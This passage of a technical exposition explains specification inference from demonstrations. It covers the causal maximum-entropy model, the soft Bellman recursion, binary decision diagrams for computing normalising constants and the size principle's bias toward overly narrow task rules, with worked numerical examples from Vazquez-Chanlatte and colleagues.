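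Log-sum-exp exceeds the largest Q by at most ln|A|. When θ is large, the differences between good and bad actions are much larger than ln|A|, and the recursion approaches the ordinary Bellman equation of reinforcement learning, which takes the maximum. The recursion is therefore called the soft Bellman recursion.

The non-causal model's recursion differs only at the chance steps, where, as Levine shows, it replaces the average of V with ln E[exp V]. A very good outcome can dominate that expression even if it is improbable, so the agent seeks risks. The effect is large at θ = 10, the value used in the 2021 paper's experiments. At that value, R has a causal Q of 1.0 out of a possible 10 and a non-causal Q of 7.7. The causal agent chooses R about once in 3,000 runs, and the non-causal agent once in ten. Levine restores the ordinary average by holding the environment's probabilities fixed while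 fitting the policy.

Two errors in the literature can confuse a reader who checks these equations. One sentence in the paper by Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia swaps the two operations, placing the log-sum-exp at the chance steps and the average at the agent's choices, but the paper's formulas place them correctly. A remark in Vazquez-Chanlatte's dissertation says that the rationality coefficient weights the entropy, which would make a more "rational" agent more random. In the surrounding text and the recursion, the coefficient weights success.

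The values depend on the whole history because tasks such as the water rule do, so a literal calculation grows exponentially with T.

Any two different numbers can replace 1 for success and 0 for failure. Vazquez-Chanlatte observes that a policy with the right success rate also has the right average payoff under the new numbers, so the set of admissible policies and the policy in it with the most causal entropy stay the same. Swapping the two numbers turns a rule into its negation. When p is fitted to the data, a rule and its negation therefore still get the same score in the causal model, and the analyst still needs the condition that p is at least q.

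### Matching a success rate, and when no θ can

An analyst who wants a particular success rate has to find the θ that produces it. The environment usually rules out a closed formula, but the success rate rises steadily with θ, so it is easy to search for the right value. Vazquez-Chanlatte doubles an upper limit on θ until the success rate there is high enough, then repeatedly bisects the interval. For S and R with a target of 80%, the search runs as follows.

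| θ tried | Success rate | What the search concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2% | Too low, so double |
| 2 | 76.6% | Too low, so double |
| 4 | 86.9% | High enough, so θ lies between 2 and 4 |
| 3 | 83.3% | θ lies between 2 and 3 |
| 2.5 | 80.5% | θ lies between 2 and 2.5 |
| 2.25 | 78.7% | θ lies between 2.25 and 2.5 |

Each halving doubles the precision. After ten halvings, the original interval of width 2 has shrunk to 0.002.

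The search fails if the target exceeds the success rate of the best possible policy. However large θ becomes, the agent can do no better than choose S every time, which succeeds in 90% of runs, so with a target of 95% the doubling would never end. The non-causal formula produces an answer even when the target is unreachable. If R were the only action available, setting p = 0.8 would still give successful runs a total probability of 0.8, although no agent could succeed more than 10% of the time.

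The ceiling matters because small samples often exceed it. If a demonstrator always chooses S, the chance of success in all of five runs is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The observed fraction is then 1, which no policy can match. The analyst can find the ceiling beforehand by running the recursion with a final value of 1 for success and the maximum in place of the log-sum-exp, and then keep p below it. Fixing θ avoids this problem because the agent can achieve the success rate for any finite θ.

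The same limit applies when engineers design a controller rather than explain a demonstrator's behavior. In *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Junges and colleagues (2021) consider a drone that has to test how another drone behaves in traffic. It must never collide, must visit four houses within ten minutes with probability at least 0.8, and should otherwise be as unpredictable as possible, so that the test covers a variety of situations. Success and unpredictability trade off, and some combinations are impossible. With S and R, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time can have at most 0.38 nats of causal entropy, and this maximum falls to 0.23 nats at 85% and zero at 90%. Raising θ moves the agent along this boundary.

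### What one run adds to the score

With the policy in hand, the score of a run is the sum of ln π(a | h) over its steps, plus T ln|A|, because random action gives each move a probability of 1/|A|. The transition probabilities cancel. The formula says little about why a run scores well, but rearranging it helps. Write Vₜ for the value of the history after t steps and Qₜ for the value of the action that the agent then takes. Each step contributes

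Qₜ − Vₜ = (Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ) + (Qₜ − Vₜ₊₁).

The differences Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ telescope when added up, which means that all the intermediate values cancel and only V_T − V₀ remains. V_T is θ for a run that satisfies the rule and 0 for one that doesn't. The score of a trace is therefore

score(ξ) = θ · [1 if ξ satisfies φ, else 0] − (V₀ − T ln|A|) + Σ (Qₜ − Vₜ₊₁).

The first term rewards success. The term in V₀ is the same for every run and penalizes the rule according to how easy it is to satisfy. The sum at the end measures luck, because Qₜ is the average value the agent could expect after its action and Vₜ₊₁ is the value it actually got. Bad luck makes Qₜ − Vₜ₊₁ positive, which raises the score, and good luck lowers it.

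| Run | Success | Charge | Luck | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, success | 2.43 | −1.63 | −0.24 | 0.56 |
| S, failure | 0 | −1.63 | 2.19 | 0.56 |
| R, success | 2.43 | −1.63 | −2.19 | −1.39 |
| R, failure | 0 | −1.63 | 0.24 | −1.39 |

If an agent chooses S and fails, it loses the 2.43 nats for success, but the correction adds back 2.19 because the failure was an accident with a one-in-ten chance. If an agent chooses R and wins, the correction subtracts nearly all of its reward. In both cases, the correction removes exactly the part of the result that the agent did not control.

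The size of the correction depends on both how much the bad luck hurt the agent and how improbable it was. If an agent in the two-attempt version chooses S twice and fails both times, the correction is only 0.72 nats for the first failure, because another attempt remains, but 2.19 nats for the second, which is final. The whole run scores 0.83 nats, so an agent pursuing the task is about 2.3 times as likely to produce it as one acting at random.

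Before each chance step, the expected correction is zero, whatever the agent has just done. Over a very large number of runs, the correction averages out, and the score per run approaches θ times the demonstrator's true success rate, minus the charge. The causal score then depends on the demonstrations only through their success rate, as the non-causal score does. Gleave and Toyer make the corresponding step in their derivation for inverse reinforcement learning and warn that it is valid for the demonstrator's true distribution but not for a finite sample. Specification inference often has only one to six demonstrations, so the correction can decide the ranking.

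If the environment contains no chance, every Qₜ equals the next Vₜ₊₁ and the luck term disappears. Unrolling the recursion then gives exp V₀ as a plain sum over all |A|^T action sequences, with e^θ for each one that satisfies the rule and 1 for each of the others. Since a share q of them satisfies it,

V₀ − T ln|A| = ln(q e^θ + 1 − q) = ln Z,

with the same normalising constant Z as before. A successful run scores θ − ln Z = ln(p/q), and a failed run scores −ln Z = ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is the closed form of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. The closed form is also a good approximation if a given sequence of actions nearly always leads to the same states.

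### How chance can favour a broader rule

In a deterministic environment with θ fixed, narrowing a rule always improves its score as long as the demonstrations still satisfy it, because a lower random rate means a lower penalty. For a random environment, Vazquez-Chanlatte describes the best candidate as a balance between two aims. The rule should make the demonstrator's moves look like the only good ones, which favours removing traces, but it should also keep those moves from looking risky, which favours adding traces.

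In a constructed example, a robot can go north, where it lands on a charger or a drying tile with equal probability, or south, where it always lands on a white tile. In the only recording, it goes north and lands on the charger. Under the rule "reach a charger", going north succeeds half the time, and with θ = 3 the causal agent goes north 82% of the time. Under "reach a charger or a drying tile", going north always succeeds, and the agent does so 95% of the time. The recording therefore scores higher under the broad rule (0.64 nats) than under the narrow one (0.49 nats).

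The non-causal model gives the broad rule the same 0.64 nats, since chance doesn't affect whether the robot satisfies it. It gives the narrow rule 1.25 nats because it counts landing on the charger as something the robot achieved. The causal model counts only the decision to go north, which the broad rule explains better.

This protects against rules that are too narrow only when the same moves could have led to a different outcome by chance. If north always led to the charger, the two rules would make north equally attractive, and we couldn't use the recording to tell them apart.

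### Learning a task from one failed run

The luck term makes it possible to learn from a failed demonstration. When p is above q, the non-causal score always counts a failed run against a rule, whatever the agent was attempting, but the causal score does not. Suppose, on the last step, a robot one move from a charger makes that move, which succeeds with probability 31/32. If a gust of wind makes it fail, the score drops by θ for the missed success, but the luck term adds back 31/32 of θ, so the well-aimed move still gets almost full credit.

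Only moves made before the outcome was decided can count in this way. Once a robot has touched lava, nothing it does afterward can satisfy "avoid lava". All its actions then have the same Q, so the policy chooses among them with equal probability, and the remaining moves add nothing to that rule's score. A failed run therefore gives more information about a task if the failure comes late.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia also applied the causal model to the windblown robot's failed run, with the same p of 0.9 and a slip probability of 1/32 at each step. The non-causal model ranked the real task last, but the causal model makes the run more than three times as probable under the combined task as under either part alone or under random action.

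The theory predicts this reversal, since the two models differ only in how they treat chance. The reversal is modest evidence for the combined task. A factor of three is 1.1 nats. If the four explanations were equally probable beforehand, the combined task would now have a probability of a little over one half. A prior that made it a third as probable as each of its parts, because it is the longer rule, could cancel the lead. The test also covers a single run on one small grid, with a value of p that the authors chose.

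## Computing the normalising constant

Both models subtract a penalty from a run's score. The penalty is larger for rules that are easier to satisfy, and computing it is most of the work. In the non-causal model the penalty is ln Z = ln(q e^θ + 1 − q), which depends only on θ and the random rate q. In the causal model it is V₀ − T ln|A|, where V₀ is the value the backward recursion gives to the start of a run, and there is no general formula for V₀ in terms of q.

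For a single choice between two actions, with q = 0.5 and θ = 2.43, the causal charge is 1.82 nats if one action always succeeds and the other always fails. It is 1.63 nats if they succeed 90% and 10% of the time, and 1.22 nats if both succeed half the time, because the choice then makes no difference. All three tasks have the same success rate under random actions, but they differ in how much the choice of action affects success.

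Because V₀ is the largest attainable sum of causal entropy and θ times the success rate, a small increase in θ raises it by that increase times the agent's success rate at that θ, written p(θ). Adding up these increases from zero gives

V₀ − T ln|A| = ∫₀^θ p(t) dt.

As rationality increases from 0 to θ, the log of the normalising constant grows by the area under the curve of success probability against rationality. The success rate of random actions, q, gives only the left end of this curve, p(0) = q, so the analyst must rerun the recursion for every θ that the bisection tries.

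### Estimating the random rate by simulation

Calculating q exactly means adding up the probabilities of all the traces that satisfy the rule. In 2018, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues pointed out that this is #P-complete in general, which places it among the hardest problems of counting solutions. A fast method for it could also be used to determine whether any given logical formula has a solution, and nobody knows a fast general method for that. The result concerns the worst case, so q can still be easy to calculate for a simple rule on a small grid.

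One shortcut is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a simulated robot acts at random many times and we count how often it satisfies the rule. This works well for common outcomes but badly for rare ones. In a constructed example, ten demonstrations all satisfy a rule that random behaviour satisfies with probability 0.0001. The rule's non-causal score with p = 1 is therefore 10 ln(10,000), or 92.1 nats. A simulation of 100,000 runs produces about ten successes, with a standard deviation of 3.2, or 32%. With 13 successes the estimated score is 89.5 nats, and with 7 it is 95.7. An error of three nats changes the odds between two candidate rules by a factor of 20.

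More demonstrations don't average this error away, because the same estimate of q is used to score every run. More simulation reduces it slowly. Reducing the relative error to 1% takes 100 million simulated runs, and a rule that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many.

A search that keeps the highest score will also tend to pick a rare rule whose random success rate, q, was underestimated. If the true rate is 0.00001, the simulation has a 37% chance of producing no successes, which makes the estimated score infinite. Adding one imaginary success keeps the score finite but doesn't make it accurate. Even when the simulation produces some successes, underestimating q raises the score by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it, and relative errors are largest for the rarest rules.

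### Counting instead of sampling

*A Model Counter's Guide to Probabilistic Systems* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Rabe and Seshia, 2019) turns the calculation into a problem about coin flips. Flipping n fair coins has 2ⁿ equally likely results. The number of results that make a Boolean function of the flips true is called its model count, and dividing this by 2ⁿ gives the probability that the function is true. For example, two flips can pick one of four moves at random, and five flips can produce a gust with probability 1/32 if a gust occurs only when all five land tails.

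No fixed number of fair coin flips can produce a probability of exactly 1/3. But two flips have four possible results, and discarding one leaves three equally likely valid results. The analyst then counts the valid results and those that also make the function true, and divides the second count by the first.

The guide illustrates this with a drunken sailor on a pier. At each step he stays where he is with probability 1/2, stumbles forward with probability 1/3 and stumbles backward with probability 1/6. He starts on the middle plank, which breaks on his fourth visit, counting the start and every step he spends standing there. Each step takes three flips, and six of their eight results are valid, so ten steps have 6¹⁰ valid results, about 60 million. The plank breaks in 25,398,396 of them, according to Vazquez-Chanlatte's dissertation, which gives a probability of 0.42. (The equation there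 is labelled "50 steps", but the count is the correct one for ten.)

Model counters are programs that find such numbers without listing the results one by one. An approximate counter adds random constraints to the formula, each removing about half of the solutions, until few enough remain to count directly. It then scales that count back up. Unlike simulation, it can bound the relative error at a chosen level of confidence, however rare the event is. If q is accurate to within 10%, the score of ten successful demonstrations is accurate to within about one nat.

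An exact counter can use a binary decision diagram (BDD), a compressed graph of a yes-or-no function of bits. In their 2018 experiment, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues estimated q by simulation, then calculated it exactly with a BDD that encoded the grid, the tile colours and the rule. Each calculation took 0.4 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.32 seconds. The search needed 172 of these calculations and took about 95 seconds, roughly 70% of which was spent finding random rates.

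Counting is fast once the diagram is built. The same is true of a wider family of circuits. *Solving Satisfiability Modulo Counting Exactly with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) notes that circuits with the right structure allow probability calculations in time polynomial in their size. The hard part is building the circuit and keeping it small. A BDD for a randomly chosen Boolean function is nearly always too large to use. Environments and tasks that people can describe briefly have more structure than a random function, and the method relies on that structure.

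### From a billion leaves to a small graph

The causal recursion works on histories. With four moves, two outcomes per move (slip or no slip) and ten steps, the tree of all histories has 8¹⁰ = 1,073,741,824 leaves.

Most of this tree is repeated. If two histories reach the same tile at the same step and leave the monitor (the automaton that checks the rule) in the same state, they have the same possible futures, so one calculation serves both. On an eight-by-eight grid, this leaves at most 64 tiles × 10 steps × 4 moves = 2,560 numbers to compute for each state of the monitor. The full task of charging, avoiding lava and drying off has a five-state monitor, so it requires at most 12,800 numbers instead of a billion leaves.

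This product of environment, monitor and clock avoids the curse of history when the monitor is small. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia acknowledge that an analyst who knows the monitor could run the recursion directly on the product. They use a BDD because it also detects repetitions that remain in the product. For example, once a robot has touched lava, its position no longer matters to a rule that forbids lava, but the product still includes every tile the robot might visit afterwards.

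To build a BDD, write each run as a string of bits, with the bits of each move followed by the coin flips that decide its outcome. A tree that tests these bits in order ends in leaves marked "satisfied" or "violated". Two rules then compress it:

- If two parts of the tree are identical, keep one and redirect the branches that led to the other.
- If both branches of a node lead to the same place, remove the node, because its bit makes no difference.

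In a constructed example with two steps, a robot moves left or right at each step, and then a coin is flipped. Moving right reaches the charger if the coin lands heads, and moving left does nothing. The rule is "reach the charger". The full tree has 15 internal nodes and 16 leaves, but compression reduces the internal nodes to four, one for each move and coin flip. Working backwards through these four nodes gives both the random rate and, for θ = 2, the causal value V.

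| Bit that the node tests | Random rate from here | V from here |
|---|---|---|
| Second coin flip | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Second move | 0.25 | 1.31 |
| First coin flip | 0.625 | 2.00 |
| First move | 0.4375 | 2.41 |

For the random rate, every node takes the average of its two branches. For V, coin-flip nodes take the average and move nodes take the log-sum-exp. A move with more than two options needs several bits, but this doesn't change the result, because taking the log-sum-exp of two pairs of numbers, and then of the two results, gives the log-sum-exp of all four. Averages over fair coin flips split in the same way.

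The computation must also account for nodes removed from the diagram. If the first flip lands heads, the robot has succeeded whatever its second move, so the diagram skips the node for that move. The agent can still make the move in two ways, and both contribute to its entropy. The log-sum-exp of two equal values α is α + ln 2, so a branch that skips k action bits must add k ln 2 to the value it leads to. Skipped coin flips add nothing, since the average of two equal values is that value. In the example, heads on the first flip is worth 2 + ln 2 = 2.69, and the first coin-flip node averages this with 1.31.

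The correction also gives the right score, zero, for the rule that every run satisfies. The diagram for this rule is a single node marked "satisfied". With ten steps and two bits per move, V₀ = θ + 20 ln 2, which is θ + T ln|A|. Subtracting T ln|A| leaves θ, which cancels the θ that every run receives for satisfying the rule.

Vazquez-Chanlatte reports that leaving out the correction made no qualitative difference in his experiments, and suggests omitting it if that makes the program simpler. But omitting it changes the predicted behaviour. In the two-step example, the agent's first move is to the right with probability 0.67 with the correction and 0.59 without it. The uncorrected recursion undervalues early success because it leaves out the agent's freedom of action afterwards. This may not matter in a search that only needs to find promising candidates, but it matters when two final scores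 are close.

For some functions, the order in which the diagram tests the bits also greatly affects its size. An analyst who wants only the random rate can use whichever order gives the smallest diagram, because averages are the same in any order. For the causal value, however, the diagram must test each move before the coin flip that follows it. Otherwise the calculation would describe an agent that sees the flip before choosing, which is the foresight the causal model was designed to remove.

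### Building the graph without building the tree

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia build the compressed diagram without first writing out the billion leaves, because compression would be of little use if the computer had to do that. They describe one time step as a small logical circuit and join ten copies end to end. The program keeps the diagram compressed after every addition. Combining two BDDs of n and m nodes with "and" or "or" gives at most n × m nodes, and usually far fewer.

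Vazquez-Chanlatte's dissertation describes such a circuit for the grid. One eight-bit string stores the robot's column and another stores its row, each with a single 1 marking the position. A move shifts one of the 1s by one place. A move off the grid would push the 1 off the end of its string, leaving only zeros, so a second circuit checks for an all-zero string and marks the move as invalid.

A third circuit monitors the task. For "historically a", such as "avoid lava", it stores a single bit, which starts at 1 and stays at 1 only as long as a holds.

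Invalid moves lead to a third kind of leaf, which the recursion ignores. The same method handles environments where the number of moves is not a power of two. For example, three moves need two bits, so one of the four bit patterns is invalid.

Runs of varying length also fit into this scheme. If each step ends the run with probability γ, a few extra coin flips per step decide whether it ends, and the diagram skips everything after the end. The analyst still has to set a maximum run length, but it need not be very long, because the chance that a run outlasts T steps is (1 − γ)^T. With γ = 0.31, a limit of 19 steps cuts off fewer than one run in a thousand.

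Older planning methods based on BDDs store the transition probabilities of a single step in a diagram with many different end values. According to Vazquez-Chanlatte, tracking each state's probability removes much of the repetition that makes compression work. His encoding stores whole runs and only their verdicts, so it can merge two situations even if one is far less likely than the other. He adds that the encoding was later used to check Markov chains over a fixed number of steps, and that it noticeably outperformed leading tools on several standard benchmarks.

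### Recovering coin flips that nobody recorded

The diagram takes moves and coin flips, but a recorded demonstration contains moves and tiles. Before scoring the demonstration, the program has to find flips that would have produced it. If the robot tried to go up from one tile and ended on the tile to its left, the program looks for results of the five flips that turn "up" into "left". This is a satisfiability problem, which means finding bit values that make a formula true, and general solvers can solve such small cases almost immediately.

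Usually many results would explain a recorded move. When the robot moves as intended, 31 of the 32 possible results would. The program can use any of them, because they all put the robot on the same tile and so lead to the same node of the diagram. It then follows the recorded run through the diagram and adds up the logarithms of the action probabilities. Trying every result would take at most 32 checks per step, or 1,920 for six runs of ten steps. On a uniform grid, the program can reuse most of the answers because a slip works the same way everywhere.

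### How large the graph can become

Write c for the number of coin flips per step and S_φ for the set of monitor states. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia prove that the number of nodes is at most

T · (log₂|A| + c) · 2^c · |A| · |S| · |S_φ|.

The first two factors multiply to the number of bits in a run. The rest is an upper bound on how many different nodes can test the same bit. At any point in a run, the final verdict depends on the past only through the robot's tile, the state of the monitor and the bits of the current step that the diagram has already tested, so each bit has at most one node for each combination of these.

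On the grid, with ten steps, four moves and five flips, the bound is 70 × 8,192 = 573,440 nodes per monitor state. This is 224 times the product's 2,560, so the bound does not predict how large a diagram will be. It is useful because it limits how fast a diagram can grow with the length of a run. Doubling the length doubles the bound but squares the number of leaves in the full tree.

The coin flips add more to the bound. Each additional flip doubles the factor 2^c but only halves the rounding error in the environment's probabilities. The dissertation offers a more compact encoding, in which a single coin has the required bias and its node takes a weighted average. A slip with probability 1/32 then takes one bit instead of five, and the bound falls from 573,440 to 15,360 per monitor state.

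The bound is proportional to the number of monitor states, which can grow exponentially with the length of the rule. To check "visit n colours in any order", for example, a monitor has to store which colours the robot has already visited, which takes 2ⁿ states. In the worst case, an arbitrary rule needs a monitor as large as the original tree. The number of environment states can also grow exponentially. One robot on the grid has 64 positions, and two robots have 4,096 pairs of positions.

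For a collection X of demonstrations and a bisection that stops at precision ε, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia bound the running time by

O(|X| · log(1/ε) · poly(T, |S|, |S_φ|, |A|, 2^c)),

where "poly" stands for some polynomial in the quantities listed. The diagram depends on the environment and the rule but not on θ. The program therefore builds it once per candidate, and each θ that the bisection tries costs one pass over the nodes.

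### Six demonstrations and eight rules

In their experiment with six runs of the full task, one of which failed, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia used an eight-by-eight grid where the robot slips left with probability 1/32. The eight candidates are all the combinations of three requirements, including the empty combination, which every run satisfies. They fitted θ separately for each candidate.

| Rule | BDD nodes | Size of product | Build time (s) | Score (nats) |
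|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 1 | 2,560 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Avoid lava | 1,797 | 5,120 | 1.5 | −22 |
| Eventually recharge | 1,628 | 5,120 | 1.2 | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | 850 | 7,680 | 1.6 | −10 |
| Avoid lava, recharge | 523 | 7,680 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Avoid lava, don't recharge while wet | 1,913 | 7,680 | 1.5 | −2 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 1,842 | 12,800 | 2.0 | 15 |
| All three (the true task) | 577 | 12,800 | 1.6 | 27 |

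The paper gives the product's size as 2,560 per monitor state, so the table's product size for each rule is 2,560 times the number of states in that rule's smallest monitor. For the true task, the BDD is 22 times smaller than the product and nearly 5,000 times smaller than the proven bound. For "avoid lava", it is less than three times smaller than the product. The comparison somewhat overstates the BDD's advantage, because the product's figure counts all 64 tiles at every step, including those the robot could not yet have reached.

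A longer rule can have a smaller diagram. The diagrams for "avoid lava" and "eventually recharge" have 1,797 and 1,628 nodes. Combining them could have produced almost three million nodes, but the result has 523, probably because the outcome of many runs is decided early under the joint rule. A run fails as soon as the robot touches lava or can no longer reach a charger safely in the remaining steps.

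The demonstrations are about 160,000 times as probable under the true task as under the runner-up, a lead of 12 nats. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia attribute the runner-up's rank to the runs that stayed out of the water. Because of the slipping, those runs were not the best way to do the full task, and they look better under a rule that ignores lava.

The scores of individual requirements reveal very little about their combined score. The three requirements score −22, 5 and −10 separately, which add up to −27, but they score +27 together. Adding the lava requirement lowers the score of "eventually recharge" by one nat but raises the score of "recharge, but not while wet" by 12. A learner that dropped "avoid lava" because it scored badly alone would never reach the right answer.

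### How a fitted rule can score below random action

Three of the rules score below zero. That cannot happen in the non-causal model when p is fitted, and the paper does not explain why it happens here. The telescoped form of the causal score suggests an explanation. Adding it up over n runs, with the agent's success rate equal to the observed fraction, gives

score = n · (T ln|A| − H(A‖S)) + total luck term.

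The first part is never negative, because no policy has more causal entropy than random action. A fitted rule can therefore score below zero only if the luck term is negative enough to outweigh the first part. Good luck makes the luck term negative, so when a rule scores below zero, the demonstrator must have taken risks that look bad under that rule and succeeded anyway.

Suppose a demonstrator can choose between S, which succeeds 90% of the time, and R, which succeeds 10% of the time. The demonstrator chooses R five times and succeeds in four of those runs. A causal agent matches this 80% success rate by choosing S in 87.5% of runs. Each choice of R scores −1.39 nats, so the five runs score −6.9. The four successes do not raise the score, because an agent that wanted to succeed would rarely have chosen R.

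"Avoid lava" probably scores −22 for a similar reason. A robot that only had to avoid lava would stay well away from it, but a robot heading for a charger may have to pass next to it, where a slip could ruin the run. If a slip has probability 1/32 and would turn certain success into failure, each pass without a slip lowers the score by θ/32, which is 0.3 nats at θ = 10 and 3.1 nats at θ = 100.

The exact figure of −22 therefore deserves little weight. If all six runs avoided lava, which the paper does not state explicitly, the observed fraction is 1. Every finite θ leaves some chance of failure, so none matches that fraction exactly, and the fitted θ depends on where the search stopped. The paper does not list the fitted values. Stopping at a higher θ would have lowered the score further. The ranking of the true task is more reliable, because its observed fraction is five out of six, which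 a finite θ can probably match.

### The same calculation as a design tool

Engineers can use the same recursion to design a deliberately unpredictable controller, such as the one for the test drone. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2021) call this problem entropic control improvisation. The task is to find a policy that always obeys a strict rule, satisfies a second rule with probability at least p and has a causal entropy of at least h, or to report that no such policy exists.

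The paper goes beyond the inference problem by allowing an opponent. Suppose the test drone shares its airspace with a new drone with an unknown controller. If the engineer assumes the new drone might do anything, the test drone has to stay so far away that it tests very little. Estimating a fixed probability that the new drone turns round at each house takes a lot of data. As a compromise, the paper uses an interval, such as a turning probability between 1% and 2%, and the opponent may choose the worst value in it at every step.

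Without an opponent, the algorithm resembles the search for a success rate. Vazquez-Chanlatte first removes, in one backward pass, every move after which a violation of the strict rule is possible. He then doubles θ until the causal entropy falls to h, and bisects. The running time is proportional to the size of the graph times log θ* times log(1/Δ), where θ* is the largest θ needed and Δ is the precision. He reports that θ = 100 already gives a nearly optimal policy in practice.

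An agent facing an opponent can do better by adjusting θ during the run than by keeping it fixed. It starts by assuming that the opponent will leave it as little room for randomness as possible. If the opponent does something else, the agent can expect more entropy than it needs for the rest of the run, so it raises θ until the surplus is gone, which increases its probability of success. Vazquez-Chanlatte proves that policies of this kind can achieve every combination of success probability and entropy that any policy can guarantee.

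His experiments used square grids about four to eight tiles wide, with 6 to 18 rounds of moves. Computing time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the game graph, which grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. The largest case he describes, an eight-by-eight grid with 18 rounds, has a graph of 6,861 nodes. He compares this with about 37,000 for a direct encoding, but the factors he lists (4,096 pairs of positions, 36 turns and 32 monitor states) multiply to about 4.7 million, so the saving is much larger than he claims.

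### When exact calculation is out of reach

A BDD needs a complete model of the environment, encoded in bits. This rules out environments that the analyst can learn about only by trying them out, and continuous movement unless the space is divided into tiles. For future work, Vazquez-Chanlatte proposes replacing the BDD with either a neural network that learns the policy from experience or Monte Carlo tree search, which explores only the more promising parts of the tree.

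A yes-or-no task makes such learning hard because a network that starts out acting at random almost never satisfies a demanding rule, so it almost never receives any reward. Vazquez-Chanlatte suggests hindsight experience replay, which trains one network on many tasks at once. A run that fails at its own task often satisfies another, and the program relabels it as a success at that one. For example, if a robot sets out for the charger but ends up on a drying tile, its run becomes an example of how to reach a drying tile.

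An approximate policy causes the same problem as estimating q by simulation. The score sums the log probability of every action, so small errors accumulate if they are in the same direction. An average error of 0.03 nats per move adds up to 3 nats over ten runs of ten moves, which is enough to reverse a close ranking. In the six-run experiment, the same error would have added up to 1.8 nats, too little to overturn the 12-nat lead.

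## Guarding against tasks that are too specific

If two rules fit the demonstrations equally well, the narrower one scores higher, at least in a deterministic world. When the success rate p is 1, each demonstration adds ln(1/q) to the score of a rule that it satisfies. The inference needs this preference because "anything goes" fits every demonstration, so a learner that checked only whether a rule fits would have no reason to choose "reach a charger" instead. But the preference has no built-in limit, and the narrowest rule that fits a handful of demonstrations is rarely the demonstrator's task.

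### The size principle

Joshua Tenenbaum and Tom Griffiths described the same preference, which they called the "size principle", in their research on how people learn concepts from a few examples. Suppose someone draws numbers at random from those between 1 and 100 that obey a secret rule, and the first four are 2, 8, 16 and 64. "Even number" and "power of two" both fit, but the range contains 50 even numbers and only seven powers of two, counting 1. The chance of drawing these four numbers in this order is (1/50)⁴ under "even number" and (1/7)⁴ under "power of two", which is about 2,600 times higher.

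Vazquez-Chanlatte credits Griffiths with the connection to task inference. In a deterministic world, the model's demonstrator with p = 1 produces each of a rule's N satisfying sequences with probability 1/N, as in the number example. The closed form of the non-causal model extends this to demonstrators who sometimes fail and replaces the count N with the random rate q.

The size principle assumes that the examples are random draws from the concept. A person who drives a robot to a charger doesn't choose randomly among all the routes that work, and more data cannot correct the resulting errors.

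### A rule that lists the recordings

In a constructed example, a robot makes ten moves in a deterministic world with four possible moves per step. Ten distinct demonstrations all satisfy the true task, which random moves satisfy 1% of the time. With p = 1, the true task scores 10 ln(100), or 46.1 nats. Only ten of the 1,048,576 possible sequences satisfy the rule "repeat one of these ten demonstrations exactly", so that rule scores 10 ln(104,858), or 115.6 nats. Under the model, the demonstrations are about 10³⁰ times as probable given this rule as given the true task.

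The 2018 method does not penalize overly specific rules. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that when the same demonstrations satisfy several nested rules, the narrowest rule scores highest. Their prior gives equal probability to every candidate that meets the condition p ≥ q. Only the choice of candidate class prevents a rule that just lists the demonstrations from scoring highest.

A prior based on description length counteracts the preference for overly specific tasks. Writing down ten runs of ten moves takes 200 bits, at two bits per move. If each bit halves a rule's prior probability, it subtracts ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the rule's score, so the list loses 138.6 nats and ends at −23.0. A true task that takes L bits ends at 46.1 − 0.69L, which is higher as long as L is below about 100. A shorter code that ignores the order of the runs would save about 22 bits and lower this limit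 to about 78.

Each distinct run of T moves takes T ln|A| nats to write down, but listing n runs adds only T ln|A| − ln n per run to the score. This gain can never make up for the length of the list, so the list always ends up below "anything goes", which scores zero and takes very few bits.

The true task must also score higher than "anything goes", which is harder. Its 46.1 nats offset a complexity penalty of about 66 bits. After ten demonstrations, a task of 80 bits would score higher than the 200-bit list but still lower than "anything goes". Each further demonstration offsets another 6.6 bits, so a prior of this kind delays the discovery of complicated tasks but doesn't prevent it.

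### Clauses that hold by accident

A less extreme error is to add an unnecessary clause to the true task, such as "and never enter the top row". Suppose half of the successful sequences satisfy the clause. Adding the clause halves q, so if every demonstration satisfies it, the score rises by ln 2 per demonstration. After ten demonstrations, the narrower task scores 6.9 nats higher, a factor of 1,024.

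If the demonstrator behaves as the model assumes, this seldom happens to any particular clause. A demonstrator who picks among successful sequences at random satisfies the clause half the time, so the chance that all ten runs satisfy it is 1 in 1,024, the reciprocal of the misleading factor.

A similar limit holds for every wrong rule, provided that the analyst fixes p in advance and the demonstrator follows the model. Let R be the probability of the recordings under the wrong rule divided by their probability under the true one. The average of R is the sum, over every possible set of recordings, of R times the set's probability under the true rule. The true probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the probabilities under the wrong rule, which is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 reaches k or more with probability at most 1/k. A given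 wrong rule therefore outscores the true one by ln k nats or more with probability at most 1/k.

The risks add up when there are many candidates. The 2018 experiment had 930, of which at most one could be right. Keeping the total risk to at most 5% requires 929/k ≤ 0.05, so k must be at least 18,580, a margin of about 9.8 nats. If the true rule is among the candidates and one candidate leads all the others by more than this margin, the analyst can accept that candidate with at most a 5% risk of error.

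Smaller leads are much less reliable. If a class contained 930 unrelated clauses that each halved q, there would be a 60% chance that at least one of them held in all ten demonstrations by luck, and the top candidate would be wrong more often than right. Real candidates overlap, which lowers this chance, but having fewer demonstrations raises it. With five demonstrations, each such clause has a 1 in 32 chance of holding in all of them.

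A 9.8-nat lead is also hard to reach with only five demonstrations. If all five satisfy both leading rules, such a lead requires the winner's random rate to be about one-seventh of the runner-up's. The 2018 paper reports which of its 930 candidates won after five demonstrations, but not the size of its lead. In Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's six-run experiment, the true task led seven rivals by 12 nats. With a fixed p and a demonstrator who followed the model, the risk of a wrong rule leading by that much would be at most 1 in 23,000.

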